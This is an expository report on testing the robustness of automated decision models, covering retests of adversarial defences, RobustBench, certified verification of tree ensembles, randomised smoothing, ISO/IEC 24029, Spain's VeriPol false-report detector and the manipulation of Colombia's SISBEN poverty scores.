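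Both teams tailored their attacks by hand, which takes time and expertise. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program that runs a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings and counts a model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models and measured lower adversarial accuracy than the developers had published for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

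| Defence | Retested by | Published accuracy under attack | After the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a second network | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Recoding pixel values, plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| A component that breaks the gradient, plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
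| Several networks joined by an error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
| Averaging over blends with other images | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | Croce and Hein | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 version | Croce and Hein | 47.04% | 44.04% |

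The rows use different image sets and let the attack change the images by different amounts, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The 32.8% figure covers only images that the model got right before the attack.

Plain adversarial training lost only three points of accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues could not overturn its developers' claims. Adding another defence to it sometimes lowered accuracy. In their tests, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on its own but 30% when combined with recoded pixels, a drop of 17 points. The combination's developers had reported 80%, which would have made recoding the pixels seem to add 33 points.

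### Why the first tests were too weak

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, and some defences disrupt the gradient without removing the errors. For instance, if a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the attack has no direction to follow. Randomness inside the model causes a similar problem, because the best direction differs each time the model runs. A tester who searches in another way can still find the images that fool the model. One model in Croce and Hein's evaluation, for which the developers had published an accuracy of 31.4%, kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0.00% under another.

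Other testers stopped too early. The developers of the networks trained to differ from one another ran their main attacks for ten steps per image. Tramèr and colleagues took larger steps, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It then fell to 10% when they ran the attack for 250 steps, to 7% when they tried three times per image, and to zero when they added a different kind of attack. All the tools they needed already existed, so they blamed the way researchers ran their tests. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for a different defence.

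A poor adaptive attack can make a defence look useful when it does almost nothing. The developers' figure for the blending defence implied that it added about 15 points to the underlying model's 42.5%, but in the retest the gain was only 1.4 points.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that let a reader spot some weak tests from the published figures alone. One is accuracy that rises as the allowed change grows, which happened with the STG model on the loan data. Another follows from the fact that an attacker who knows the model's internals should do at least as well as one who doesn't. For the recoded pixels, the developers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but images prepared against a different model cut it to 67%, which was enough to show that 80% was too high.

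Accuracy should also fall to zero, or close to it, once the attacker can change the image as much as they like. The error-correcting defence still scored nearly 40% in its developers' tests when every pixel could move by half its full range, and they presented the curve that included this result as evidence that the defence was genuine. But with changes that large, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, and a classifier choosing among ten equally common categories can then be right only 10% of the time.

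Even a test that passes all these checks gives only an upper limit on adversarial accuracy.

### Where RobustBench stands

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, set up a public leaderboard to make robustness figures comparable. Its largest track uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets an attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. AutoAttack provides the first figure for each model, and the organisers list a lower one if somebody finds a stronger attack.

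In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models on this track. The leader, trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An undefended network scored 94.78% and 0.0%. Defences have improved a lot since the 2018 version of adversarial training, which scored 44.04% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average of 53.44% under attack for the entries, which date from 2018 to 2024.

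A perfect score may not be the right target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leading entry, predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. Tests on loan records have the same problem if a changed application should get a different decision.

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and papers rarely report by how much. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 points. If an approval document gives only the defended model's accuracy, the buyer cannot see this loss.

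A fixed test can also miss weaknesses. Under AutoAttack, a model called MeanSparse had an adversarial accuracy of 75.28%, above the current leader, but a further attack lowered it to 73.10%. Bunzel still calls it the most robust model and cites the higher figure. The accuracy of one version of the gradient-breaking defence fell from a published 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and Croce and Hein themselves describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. The organisers of RobustBench therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

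### Proofs for tree ensembles

Certified robustness gives a proven lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack. One classifier of handwritten digits had a published accuracy under attack of 96.38%, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96%. Its developers had proved that no attack within the same limits could reduce it below 93.32%. The proven bound can be low, however. One model on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

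Both of those models are neural networks. Many scoring models for records are tree ensembles, which RobustBench's rules would exclude because their gradient is zero. A tree ensemble consists of many small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the record, such as whether income is below 1,200, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. The model adds these numbers and compares the total with a cutoff.

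A small change in income has no effect on the score unless it crosses a threshold, so trees have no gradient for an attack to follow. The thresholds also make a proof possible, because all incomes between two neighbouring thresholds give the same score, and checking one of them covers the rest.

Suppose a benefits office flags a claim if it scores 1.0 or more, and its model has two trees:

- Tree 1 gives 0.7 if income is below 1,200, and 0.2 otherwise.
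- Tree 2 gives 0.4 if income is below 1,150, and 0.9 otherwise.

A claimant declares an income of 1,180. The score is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, so the model flags the claim. The office wants to know whether changing the declared income by up to 50 in either direction could remove the flag.

The quick method adds the lowest number each tree can give, 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. This is below 1.0, so it doesn't prove that the flag will stay. It doesn't show that the claimant can remove the flag either, because no income produces both numbers. Tree 1 gives 0.2 only from 1,200 upwards, and Tree 2 gives 0.4 only below 1,150.

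The exact method checks the two trees together over each range of income:

| Declared income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 to just under 1,150 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,150 to just under 1,200 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,200 to 1,230 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The lowest possible score is 1.1, which proves that no allowed change in income removes the flag. But these two trees give at least 1.1 for any income, so a model made of them alone would flag every claimant. Its flags would be perfectly robust but useless, because they wouldn't distinguish one claimant from another.

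*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) expressed this kind of check as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Each threshold question becomes a variable that is either 0 or 1. Some constraints keep the answers consistent, since an income below 1,150 must also be below 1,200. Other constraints select exactly one leaf in each tree and require the total to cross the cutoff. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the record that satisfies every constraint. If that change is larger than the threat model allows, no allowed change can reverse the model's decision on that record.

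An office can add some validity rules to this program, such as requiring each claimant to have exactly one housing category. It can also give each field its own cost, which the loan tests did not do.

Kantchelian and colleagues used their method on models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The tree ensembles classified at least 99.75% of test images correctly, yet they were the easiest of the seven models to fool, however the change to the image was measured.

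Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) took a more geometric approach in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. Each leaf corresponds to a box, meaning a range of values for every field, and two leaves can apply to the same record only if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes share at least one point. The program can therefore find the possible combinations of leaves by comparing boxes in pairs, then check whether any combination changes the answer.

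The method allows a different range for each field, so an office could let declared income move by 50 and hold fixed everything it verifies itself. Ranges alone can't express a rule that links fields, such as the instalment formula for loans. A proof can safely ignore such a rule, because it then covers all the possible records along with some impossible ones. However, the program may fail to prove that some answers are stable even when they are.

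Accurate models can do badly under formal verification. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) reports on a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, that predicted vehicle collisions with 90.4% accuracy. Only 48.9% of test cases were free of errors under all changes of up to 5% per input field.

### The cost of exact checking

Real ensembles often have hundreds of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every model. Chen and colleagues give a more detailed limit. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ fields, the time for an exact check grows no faster than the smaller of

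$$
n^K \quad \text{and} \quad (2Kn)^d
$$

With 200 trees of eight leaves each, $n^K$ is about $10^{180}$. Only fields that can move need to count towards $d$. If two fields can move, the other expression is $3{,}200^2$, or about 10 million, which a computer can handle. Limiting a test to fields that can move therefore makes it more realistic and reduces the computation needed for an exact proof. This helps only if few fields can move, since ten would give about $10^{35}$.

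For larger problems, Chen and colleagues' program gives a cautious answer instead of an exact one. It divides the trees into small groups, checks the trees within each group jointly, and adds up the worst case from each group. If both trees from the example were in one group, the answer would be exact. On a large set of physics data, the older exact method took an average of 68 minutes per case. The grouped method took 1.29 seconds and guaranteed a safe distance 79% as large as the true one. At those rates, 1,000 test claims would take 47 days with the exact method and 22 minutes with the grouped one. The program can also stop at any point and still give a valid bound, though a looser one.

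Computing time was still an obstacle in 2025. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and finds that time grows exponentially with model size. Boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, seemed easier to verify than random forests. But the models that were fastest to verify were also less robust, so fast verification alone is not a good reason for an office to choose a model. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) proposes a compositional method, which analyses a model in parts and combines the results.

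Making a model more robust can make it harder to check. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees to resist attacks that alter a few pixels by any amount. After a day, the solver was still searching for the smallest change that would fool the new model. The model resisted these attacks better than any other in the study, but it was weaker than the original trees under the three other measures of change. A model certified under one measure could therefore have become less robust under another.

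### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing a model's internals. In the standard version, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, a program makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer becomes the final answer. If its lead over the other answers is large enough, no small change to the original record can change the final answer.

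For a yes-or-no decision, the guaranteed radius is

$$
R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p$, which must be more than half, is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius limits the total change to the record, measured as in the combined attack on the loan data.

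The formula follows from how far a change to the record can shift the vote. Moving the record by a distance $r$ moves all its noisy copies with it, which in the worst case lowers the winning share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a share. The share stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 90% of copies in agreement, $R$ is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. If one unit stands for 1,000 of income and no other field changes, the answer stays the same for any misstatement of less than 320. At 99% agreement, $R$ would be 0.58, or 580 of income. Raising $\sigma$ tends to make the copies disagree, so a developer can't increase $R$ indefinitely by adding noise.

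The program estimates $p$ from a sample, so it must use a cautious lower estimate, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also applies only to the voting version of the model, so it does not hold if the office runs the original to save computing time.

Smoothing suits pictures better than administrative records. Noise makes a picture slightly grainy, but it might change the number of children in a household to 2.3. Identical claims can also get different results if the office draws fresh noise each time and the vote is close. Tramèr and colleagues found a related problem in another randomised defence, which got unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time by chance. Using more noisy copies would reduce this problem but require more computation per claim.

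### What a proof leaves out

The proof in the two-tree example covers one field. Suppose the model has a third tree that subtracts 0.2 if declared rent is above 700, and the claimant declares 650. Raising the rent to 710 lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.4, so the claim is still flagged. Changing only the income can't bring the score below 1.1. But a claim with an income of 1,210 and a rent of 710 scores 0.9 and is not flagged. Separate proofs for income and rent would both be correct, but neither would cover changing both fields at once.

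The proof also doesn't cover larger changes. If another tree subtracted 0.3 for incomes of 1,300 or more, the proof for changes of up to 50 would still hold, but a claimant who overstated their income by 120 would score 0.8 and avoid the check. The range in the proof should therefore reflect what people could plausibly declare without being caught, which can't be determined mathematically.

A proof that an answer is stable also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the claimant in the example is honest, the proof means that correcting a small mistake in their declared income won't clear them. Certified accuracy tries to address this by counting only answers that match the recorded outcome. But if an official wrongly recorded an honest claim as fraudulent, a model that reliably repeats the mistake gets credit for it.

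Faulty software around the model can also make a proof inapplicable. If the claims system reads a weekly income as monthly, or fills a blank field with zero, the model receives a record far outside the range that the proof covers. The proving software itself has limited precision, which Kantchelian and colleagues allow for with a safety margin of 0.0001 at each threshold. A proof applies to only one version of a model, so the office needs a new proof whenever the developer retrains the model.

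### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs. According to *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, its entry from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the standard gives a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, focusing on how to select, apply and manage the methods. In December 2024, CEN and CENELEC still listed an identical European version as in development.

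The choice of method matters because the quick sum and the joint check gave different results for the same two trees. The standard's stated scope includes no pass mark, such as a minimum share of cases to prove or a size of change to withstand, so a developer who cites the standard should still report the share proved and the size of change used. The scope also mentions only neural networks. A developer could take the same approach with a tree ensemble, but claiming compliance for it would go beyond the scope.

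## VeriPol: random-change tests and a police model that was withdrawn

A proof of robustness needs an exact description of the allowed changes, which is hard to write for free text. Testers of models that read text often change some words at random instead and count how often the model's answer changes. A robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) describes such a test for an example system that detects false police reports. The example doesn't name VeriPol, a real system of this kind that the Spanish National Police used from 2018 until October 2024. Nobody is known to have published a random-word test of VeriPol, but its developers published its design, weights and errors, which is enough to work out roughly what such a test could have found and what it would have missed.

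### How VeriPol scored a report

VeriPol used the text of a robbery report to estimate the likelihood that the complainant had invented the robbery, for example to claim insurance. An officer then decided what to investigate. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues built the model from 1,122 reports filed in Spain in 2015, 534 labelled "true" and 588 labelled "false" (*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, 2018).

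The program reduced each word to its dictionary form, dropped common words such as articles, and counted the rest. It also counted sentences and grammatical features such as negations. The developers removed the names of provinces and regions, because police in some places detect far more false reports than in others and they didn't want the model to learn where a report came from. A statistical method called LASSO picked the most useful features, and a logistic regression combined them into a probability:

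$$
p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j
$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in the report, $b_j$ is the weight that the model learned for it, and $b_0$ is a constant. Positive weights make the model more likely to classify the report as false. VeriPol's standard cutoff was a probability of 50%, which corresponds to $s = 0$.

Including the word "lawyer" adds 0.43 to $s$, and "bus" subtracts 0.52. Short reports that focus on the stolen phone and on what the victim couldn't see generally score as false, while reports that describe the attacker or mention a witness, a doctor or the police generally score as true. Close to the cutoff, one word can change the result. For example, a report with a probability of 45% has $s = -0.20$. Adding "lawyer" raises $s$ to 0.23 and the probability to 56%, ignoring small effects on the other counts.

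To measure accuracy, the developers trained the model on all but one of the reports, had it classify the remaining one, and repeated this for every report. VeriPol classified 91.5% of the reports correctly. It flagged 52 of the 534 true reports as false and missed 43 of the 588 false ones.

The 91.5% may be somewhat too high. The settings for the rival models in the paper imply a fixed set of 160 features, which suggests that the developers selected the features once, using all 1,122 reports. If so, each report's label influenced the choice of features later used to classify that report. With thousands of candidate features and only about a thousand reports, this can inflate accuracy substantially.

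The developers also compared VeriPol with two expert officers on 659 of the reports. The officers classified 76% and 73% of them correctly, and VeriPol 93%. The officers judged 37% and 61% of the true reports to be false, compared with 11% for VeriPol. This is a strong point in the developers' favour, since a tool that wrongly suspects one honest victim in nine may still be better than officers who suspect about half. But the officers saw only anonymised text, and in a real case they could have questioned the complainant.

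### The 2017 pilot

In June 2017, police tried VeriPol for a week in Murcia and a week in Málaga. They ran it on all new robbery reports and on every robbery case from 2017 that was still open, then interrogated complainants whose reports had scored high. According to Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, 83.54% of those interrogated confessed. The paper's table lists 80 cases closed as false, against an average of about 15 in the whole month of June in earlier years. (The text of the same paper gives 25 cases for Murcia and 39 for Málaga, which makes 64.)

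The comparison with earlier years is weak. The pilot covered a backlog of several months, and two officers who specialised in false reports travelled to each city to supervise. A week of concentrated work on old cases would probably have produced more confessions than usual even without the software. The police could have tested this by having the same specialists pick suspicious reports by hand in a similar city.

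The developers treat 83.54% as the minimum share of flags that were correct, because some liars won't confess. That holds only if the officers interrogated everyone with a high score, or a fair sample of them, and nobody confessed falsely. The paper cites research on false confessions under interrogation. The pilot also couldn't show how many false reports VeriPol missed, since the police had no reason to interrogate people with low scores.

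Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados report in *Applications of Data Science in Policing* that they surveyed 21 of the officers who took part, and all of them thought VeriPol could be useful for investigating violent robberies. The officers' enthusiasm is evidence that the tool was easy to use, but weak evidence that its scores were right.

### AESIA's word-change test

AESIA's reason for the test is that a few particular words shouldn't tip a report into the wrong category. It considers the error especially serious when a true report comes out as false, because the police may then not handle it properly. The guide isn't legally binding. Its procedure is short:

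- Testers take equal numbers of true and false reports from the test data.
- They replace 5% of the words in each report at random, using a broad list of Spanish words.
- They compare the model's answers to the new versions with its answers to the originals.

In a 400-word report, 5% is 20 words. The procedure doesn't specify how many versions of each report to make or how many changed answers would be too many, so a developer has to choose both.

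VeriPol might have passed this test easily, but that would have been weak evidence of its quality. Its published model contains about 110 terms, so most words in a report, and most words a tester would draw from a general list, have no weight of their own. Swapping one for another would barely change the score, except through features such as the proportion of nouns.

The random versions also contain wording that would never reach the model in a real report, such as a man who "harvested" a handbag. The wording of real reports varies because officers write them. An officer told AlgorithmWatch (*Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*) that they never transcribe a complainant's words exactly, and part of the VeriPol training taught officers to write in a way that the software could process. One officer might write that the victim "could barely see" the attacker, which pushes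 the score towards "false", while another might write that it was dark. A more useful test would compare the scores of two officers' reports on the same interview.

### What 300 random trials can show

Suppose testers pick 300 reports at random, make one random version of each, and find that no answer flips. If the true flip rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent trials is $(1-q)^{300}$. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

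$$
(1-q)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01
$$

The testers can therefore say that the flip rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate limit.

Police ran 49,702 reports through VeriPol in 2019, so a rate of 1% would affect almost 500 of them. The limit is also higher for the error that AESIA worries about most, in which a true report is reclassified as false. If half of the 300 reports are true, only 150 trials test for that error, and its limit is about 2%.

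Testing many versions of a few reports doesn't solve the problem. Ten versions each of 30 reports also make 300 trials, but the trials aren't independent, because nearly all versions of a report that scored 2% will stay below the cutoff. In the worst case, the 300 trials are only as informative as 30 independent ones, and the limit rises to almost 10%.

The 1% also applies only to changes drawn in the same way as the test changes. If one random change in 10,000 flips the answer, testers have about a 3% chance of finding one in 300 trials and would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance. Someone looking for such a change may find it at once.

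Someone trying to get a false report past VeriPol could have learned how from the published paper. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues note in their abstract that the model shows how to get away with a false report, and they print the weights. If the model gives a false report a 75% probability of being false, mentioning a bus, a neighbour, a beard and an officer lowers $s$ by about 1.43 and the probability to about 42%, so the report is no longer flagged. If a tester randomly draws 20 replacement words from a list of 10,000, the chance of drawing all four is about one in 86 billion. Other combinations would also work, so the true flip rate would be higher, but a random test would still give little idea of how easily a coached liar could succeed. In practice, the liar would face some obstacles, because the officer chooses the words and the police can look for the neighbour.

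ISO (2025) published a draft standard for this kind of test, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks and complements the standard on formal methods. Under the draft, developers must set and justify a maximum failure rate before the test, so that they can't choose a pass mark to fit the result. They must also document how they chose or generated the test data.

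For rare failures, the draft includes methods that search more efficiently than plain random sampling. In one, a tester makes random versions of a report, keeps the 10% that came closest to flipping the answer, makes further random changes to those, and again keeps the closest 10%. If the answer flips for the versions that remain after four such stages, the estimated flip rate is $(1/10)^4$, or one in 10,000. This estimate may take only a few thousand trials. But ISO describes such methods as "not sound" because, unlike a proof, they can miss failures.

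The draft covers only neural networks, so it wouldn't apply to VeriPol. With a logistic regression, a developer could skip most of the sampling and use the weights to work out something close to the worst change of wording.

### Doubtful labels

Like a proof, passing these tests wouldn't mean VeriPol's answers were right. The published accounts differ on how the 1,122 reports were labeled, so it is hard to judge whether the answers were right.

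According to Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, one officer with long experience of interrogation and lie detection reviewed and classified the reports over two years, discarding many whose status was uncertain. Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police* gives a firmer basis for these classifications. It says the police had closed all the cases because either a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed. One of the developers also told Digital Trends that the reports were known to be true or false. Both accounts could be right if the officer chose only from closed cases, but the paper doesn't describe the selection that way.

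If the officer relied mainly on reading the reports, the 91.5% measures how well VeriPol matches one person's opinion. The comparison with the two experts would then be much weaker evidence, because VeriPol, unlike the experts, had learned from the labels used to score them. The experts disagreed with the labels on about a quarter of the reports, and either they or the labeller could have been wrong.

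If the labels came from convictions and confessions, they are more reliable, but the true reports in the sample would then come only from cases in which police caught the thief. More than 80% of registered robberies in 2015 remained unsolved. Victims in the solved cases probably gave a better description, had a witness or noted a number plate, so VeriPol may have learned partly to tell solvable robberies from unsolvable ones. An honest victim robbed from behind by a man in a helmet would have little to describe, and the model would be more likely to label their report false.

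Leaving the uncertain reports out of the test matters under either account, because those are the cases where the police would presumably most want help.

As a further check on its example system, AESIA suggests that developers count how often words occur in true and false reports, build a simple scoring rule from the counts, and compare the rule with the model. This can reveal odd behaviour in the model, but the rule and the model are based on the same labels, so they could agree because they share the same mistakes. AESIA also proposes that officers record the model's errors for use in later training. Officers would mostly find true reports that the model classified as false, since they may never re-examine false reports that it accepted as true.

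The forensic linguist Sheila Queralt told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol had turned human uncertainty into machine uncertainty. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, raises the possibility that VeriPol worked less well for people with a weaker command of Spanish or for speakers of regional varieties, but had no data to check this. A tester would need reports of similar robberies from different groups of people, with reliable labels for each group, because random word changes wouldn't settle the question.

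### How many flags would be wrong

Slightly more than half of the reports in VeriPol's test set were false. The developers balanced the set deliberately because nobody knows the real proportion. If false reports are much rarer at a police station, a larger share of the reports it flags will come from honest people, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

According to AlgorithmWatch, VeriPol misclassifies 5 in 100 true reports and 11 in 100 false ones. If 100 of 1,000 reports were false, VeriPol would flag as false 45 of the 900 true reports and 89 of the 100 false ones. About a third of those 134 flags would be wrong.

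The developers' results are less favourable. In the full test, VeriPol misclassified 9.7% of true reports and 7.3% of false ones. At those rates, the same 1,000 reports would yield about 180 flags, 88 of them wrong. AlgorithmWatch may have taken its figures from the comparison with the two officers and swapped them, since VeriPol misclassified 11% of true reports and 4% of false ones in that comparison.

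The proportion of false reports makes an even bigger difference. The table below uses the error rates from the full test.

| Share of reports that are false | Flags per 1,000 reports | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 131 | 93 | 72% |
| 10% | 180 | 88 | 49% |
| 21% | 272 | 77 | 28% |
| 57% | 570 | 42 | 7% |

The first row is close to the official figure for 2015, when police proved 3.98% of robbery reports false. This is a minimum, because many false reports must be among the unsolved cases. The last row follows the developers' rough estimate, based on the police department that was best at exposing false reports. That department proved 154 reports false, almost 58% of its total. Applying that rate to the whole country assumes that every other department received the same share of false reports but exposed fewer of them. Critics at the University of València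 have attacked this bold assumption.

The 21% is instead the approximate share of closed robbery cases that were false reports, assuming police counted every proven false report as closed. Police had closed fewer than a fifth of the cases, and the share among unsolved cases may be higher or lower. The pilot's confession rate implies a higher figure, about 35%, if officers interrogated everyone VeriPol flagged and the model's error rates held.

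With 10% false reports, VeriPol's overall accuracy would be about 90.5%, while a program that accepted every report as true would score 90%. VeriPol is useful because it produces a shortlist in which about half of the reports are false, compared with a tenth of all reports. This could save a detective a lot of time, provided the detective knows that the other half probably come from real robbery victims.

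The developers recognised part of this problem. They considered it more serious to flag a true report than to miss a false one, noted that many of the wrong flags had probabilities near 50%, and recommended that officers adjust the cutoff or use the scores only to rank cases.

It is unclear how the police used VeriPol in practice. A source at the interior ministry told AlgorithmWatch that it flagged about one report in 20. At the published error rates, it would flag at least 9.7% of reports even if all of them were true. Either the police used a stricter cutoff, or the model behaved differently on new reports, or the source meant something else. The source may have been quoting the share of reports that police treated as false, which in 2019 was 4.7% (2,338 of the 49,702 run through VeriPol), but those decisions didn't rest on VeriPol alone.

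### The end of VeriPol

By October 2020, about 240 police stations had access to VeriPol, and police had used it on about 84,000 reports. The ministry planned to extend it to other crimes. But its use was already falling, and in 2022 police ran only 3,762 reports through it, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*. Members of a police union and of a police advocacy group told AlgorithmWatch that many officers had received no proper training, and some of them found the tool hardly accurate. The station in Vigo, which had used it since 2018, had to stop because it lacked trained officers.

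The police stopped using VeriPol altogether on 21 October 2024. The ministry told Civio that they stopped because the tool lacked validity in court. This explanation is slightly puzzling, because the ministry had earlier defended VeriPol as a complementary tool and said that police classed a report as false only after the complainant admitted it. A tool that helps officers decide whom to question doesn't have to serve as evidence. The ministry may have worried that defendants would challenge how an investigation had begun, but it didn't tell Civio this, and it didn't cite a failed accuracy or robustness test.

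A few weeks earlier, Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues (2024) had published *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*, a critical assessment of VeriPol and two other systems. They had largely finished the research in November 2022. They could obtain less information on VeriPol than on the other two systems, could not verify whether it had improved results, and described many of their own conclusions as conjecture. The timing suggests a connection with the withdrawal, but the ministry didn't mention one.

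Civio had also asked for VeriPol's technical specifications in February 2023, and that October Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide them. The ministry sent links to press releases about VeriPol's launch and a prize it had won. When Civio asked in December 2024 how many reports each station had processed and what share the tool had flagged, the ministry replied that the police no longer used VeriPol and refused to release the figures.

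## Poverty scores: how people change the data about themselves

A liar could have exploited VeriPol's published weights, though it is unclear whether anyone did. In Colombia, people exploited the formula behind a poverty score widely enough for it to show up in the national data. The score determined which families could get subsidised health insurance, and the government explained the formula to local officials in 1997.

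### A cutoff at 47

The score came from SISBEN, Colombia's system for selecting people for social programmes. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked roughly 24 questions about housing, utilities, education, income and family make-up. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family qualified for the insurance if it scored 47 or less. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

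Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. Until 1997, interviews clustered before mayoral elections, but the scores showed no consistent break at the eligibility cutoff of 47. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, so a mayor could win favour by sending interviewers. Officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

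Having the formula put officials in the position of a white-box attacker. Municipalities already ran the scoring program, so officials could presumably have found useful answers by trial and error before they had the formula, but the break appeared only afterward. By then, voters were also learning that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which gave officials a new reason to cheat.

### Ruling out honest explanations

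Scores can pile up just below the cutoff of 47 without manipulation if the formula itself produces more scores just under 47 than just over it. To check for this, Camacho and Conover counted the possible combinations of answers, about 16 billion, and found no jump at 47 or anywhere else.

People might also have become poorer, since Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in the 1999 recession. To test this, Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from their answers. In all three surveys, the distribution of scores was smooth at 47.

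The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady apart from the election peaks, and the municipalities that interviewed people later were no poorer than the earlier ones. Both findings count against another possible explanation, that municipalities got better at finding the poor.

The surveys are much smaller than the census, with 9,000 to 20,000 urban households each, and none is from the recession year. But it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a break at exactly 47 that began just after officials received the formula.

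### Who changed the answers

To find out how the cheating worked, Camacho and Conover recalculated each family's score from the recorded answers. Most results matched the score on file, and the recalculated scores had the same break at 47. This means that in most places somebody had changed the answers rather than typing a lower score over the real one.

Next, Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month with the same result on all four parts of the score. They flagged the municipalities and months where such matches were most common, which gave about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 survey, and 91% had their interviews after 1997. Honest neighbours in near-identical houses may account for some of the matches, but not for those in one municipality that recorded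 interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The interviews also had the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person, so Camacho and Conover conclude that somebody organised the cheating centrally.

Camacho and Conover mention stories of families cheating too, by hiding their belongings or borrowing children for the interview, but they didn't try to measure this.

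By one rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. Not all of it was necessarily wasted, because some of those who gained may have been poor families the formula had missed.

A robustness test like the ones on loan data, which make small changes to a borrower's own fields, would have missed most of this manipulation. In Colombia, the people who altered the records could change any answer by any amount and then copy the whole set of answers to the next family. A search for duplicate answers, or a chart of the scores around 47, would have been more useful than an attack on the formula.

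### When a change is worth the cost

Economists and computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, which designs a classifier, and a Contestant, who knows something about the classifier and can alter their record before it is applied. The Contestant weighs the better outcome against the cost of the change. In symbols, a person with the true record $x$ submits the version

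$$
x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; \big[\, b(x') - c(x, x') \,\big]
$$

where $b(x')$ is the value of the outcome that version $x'$ would bring and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of getting from $x$ to $x'$. If no change brings in more than it costs, the person leaves the record alone.

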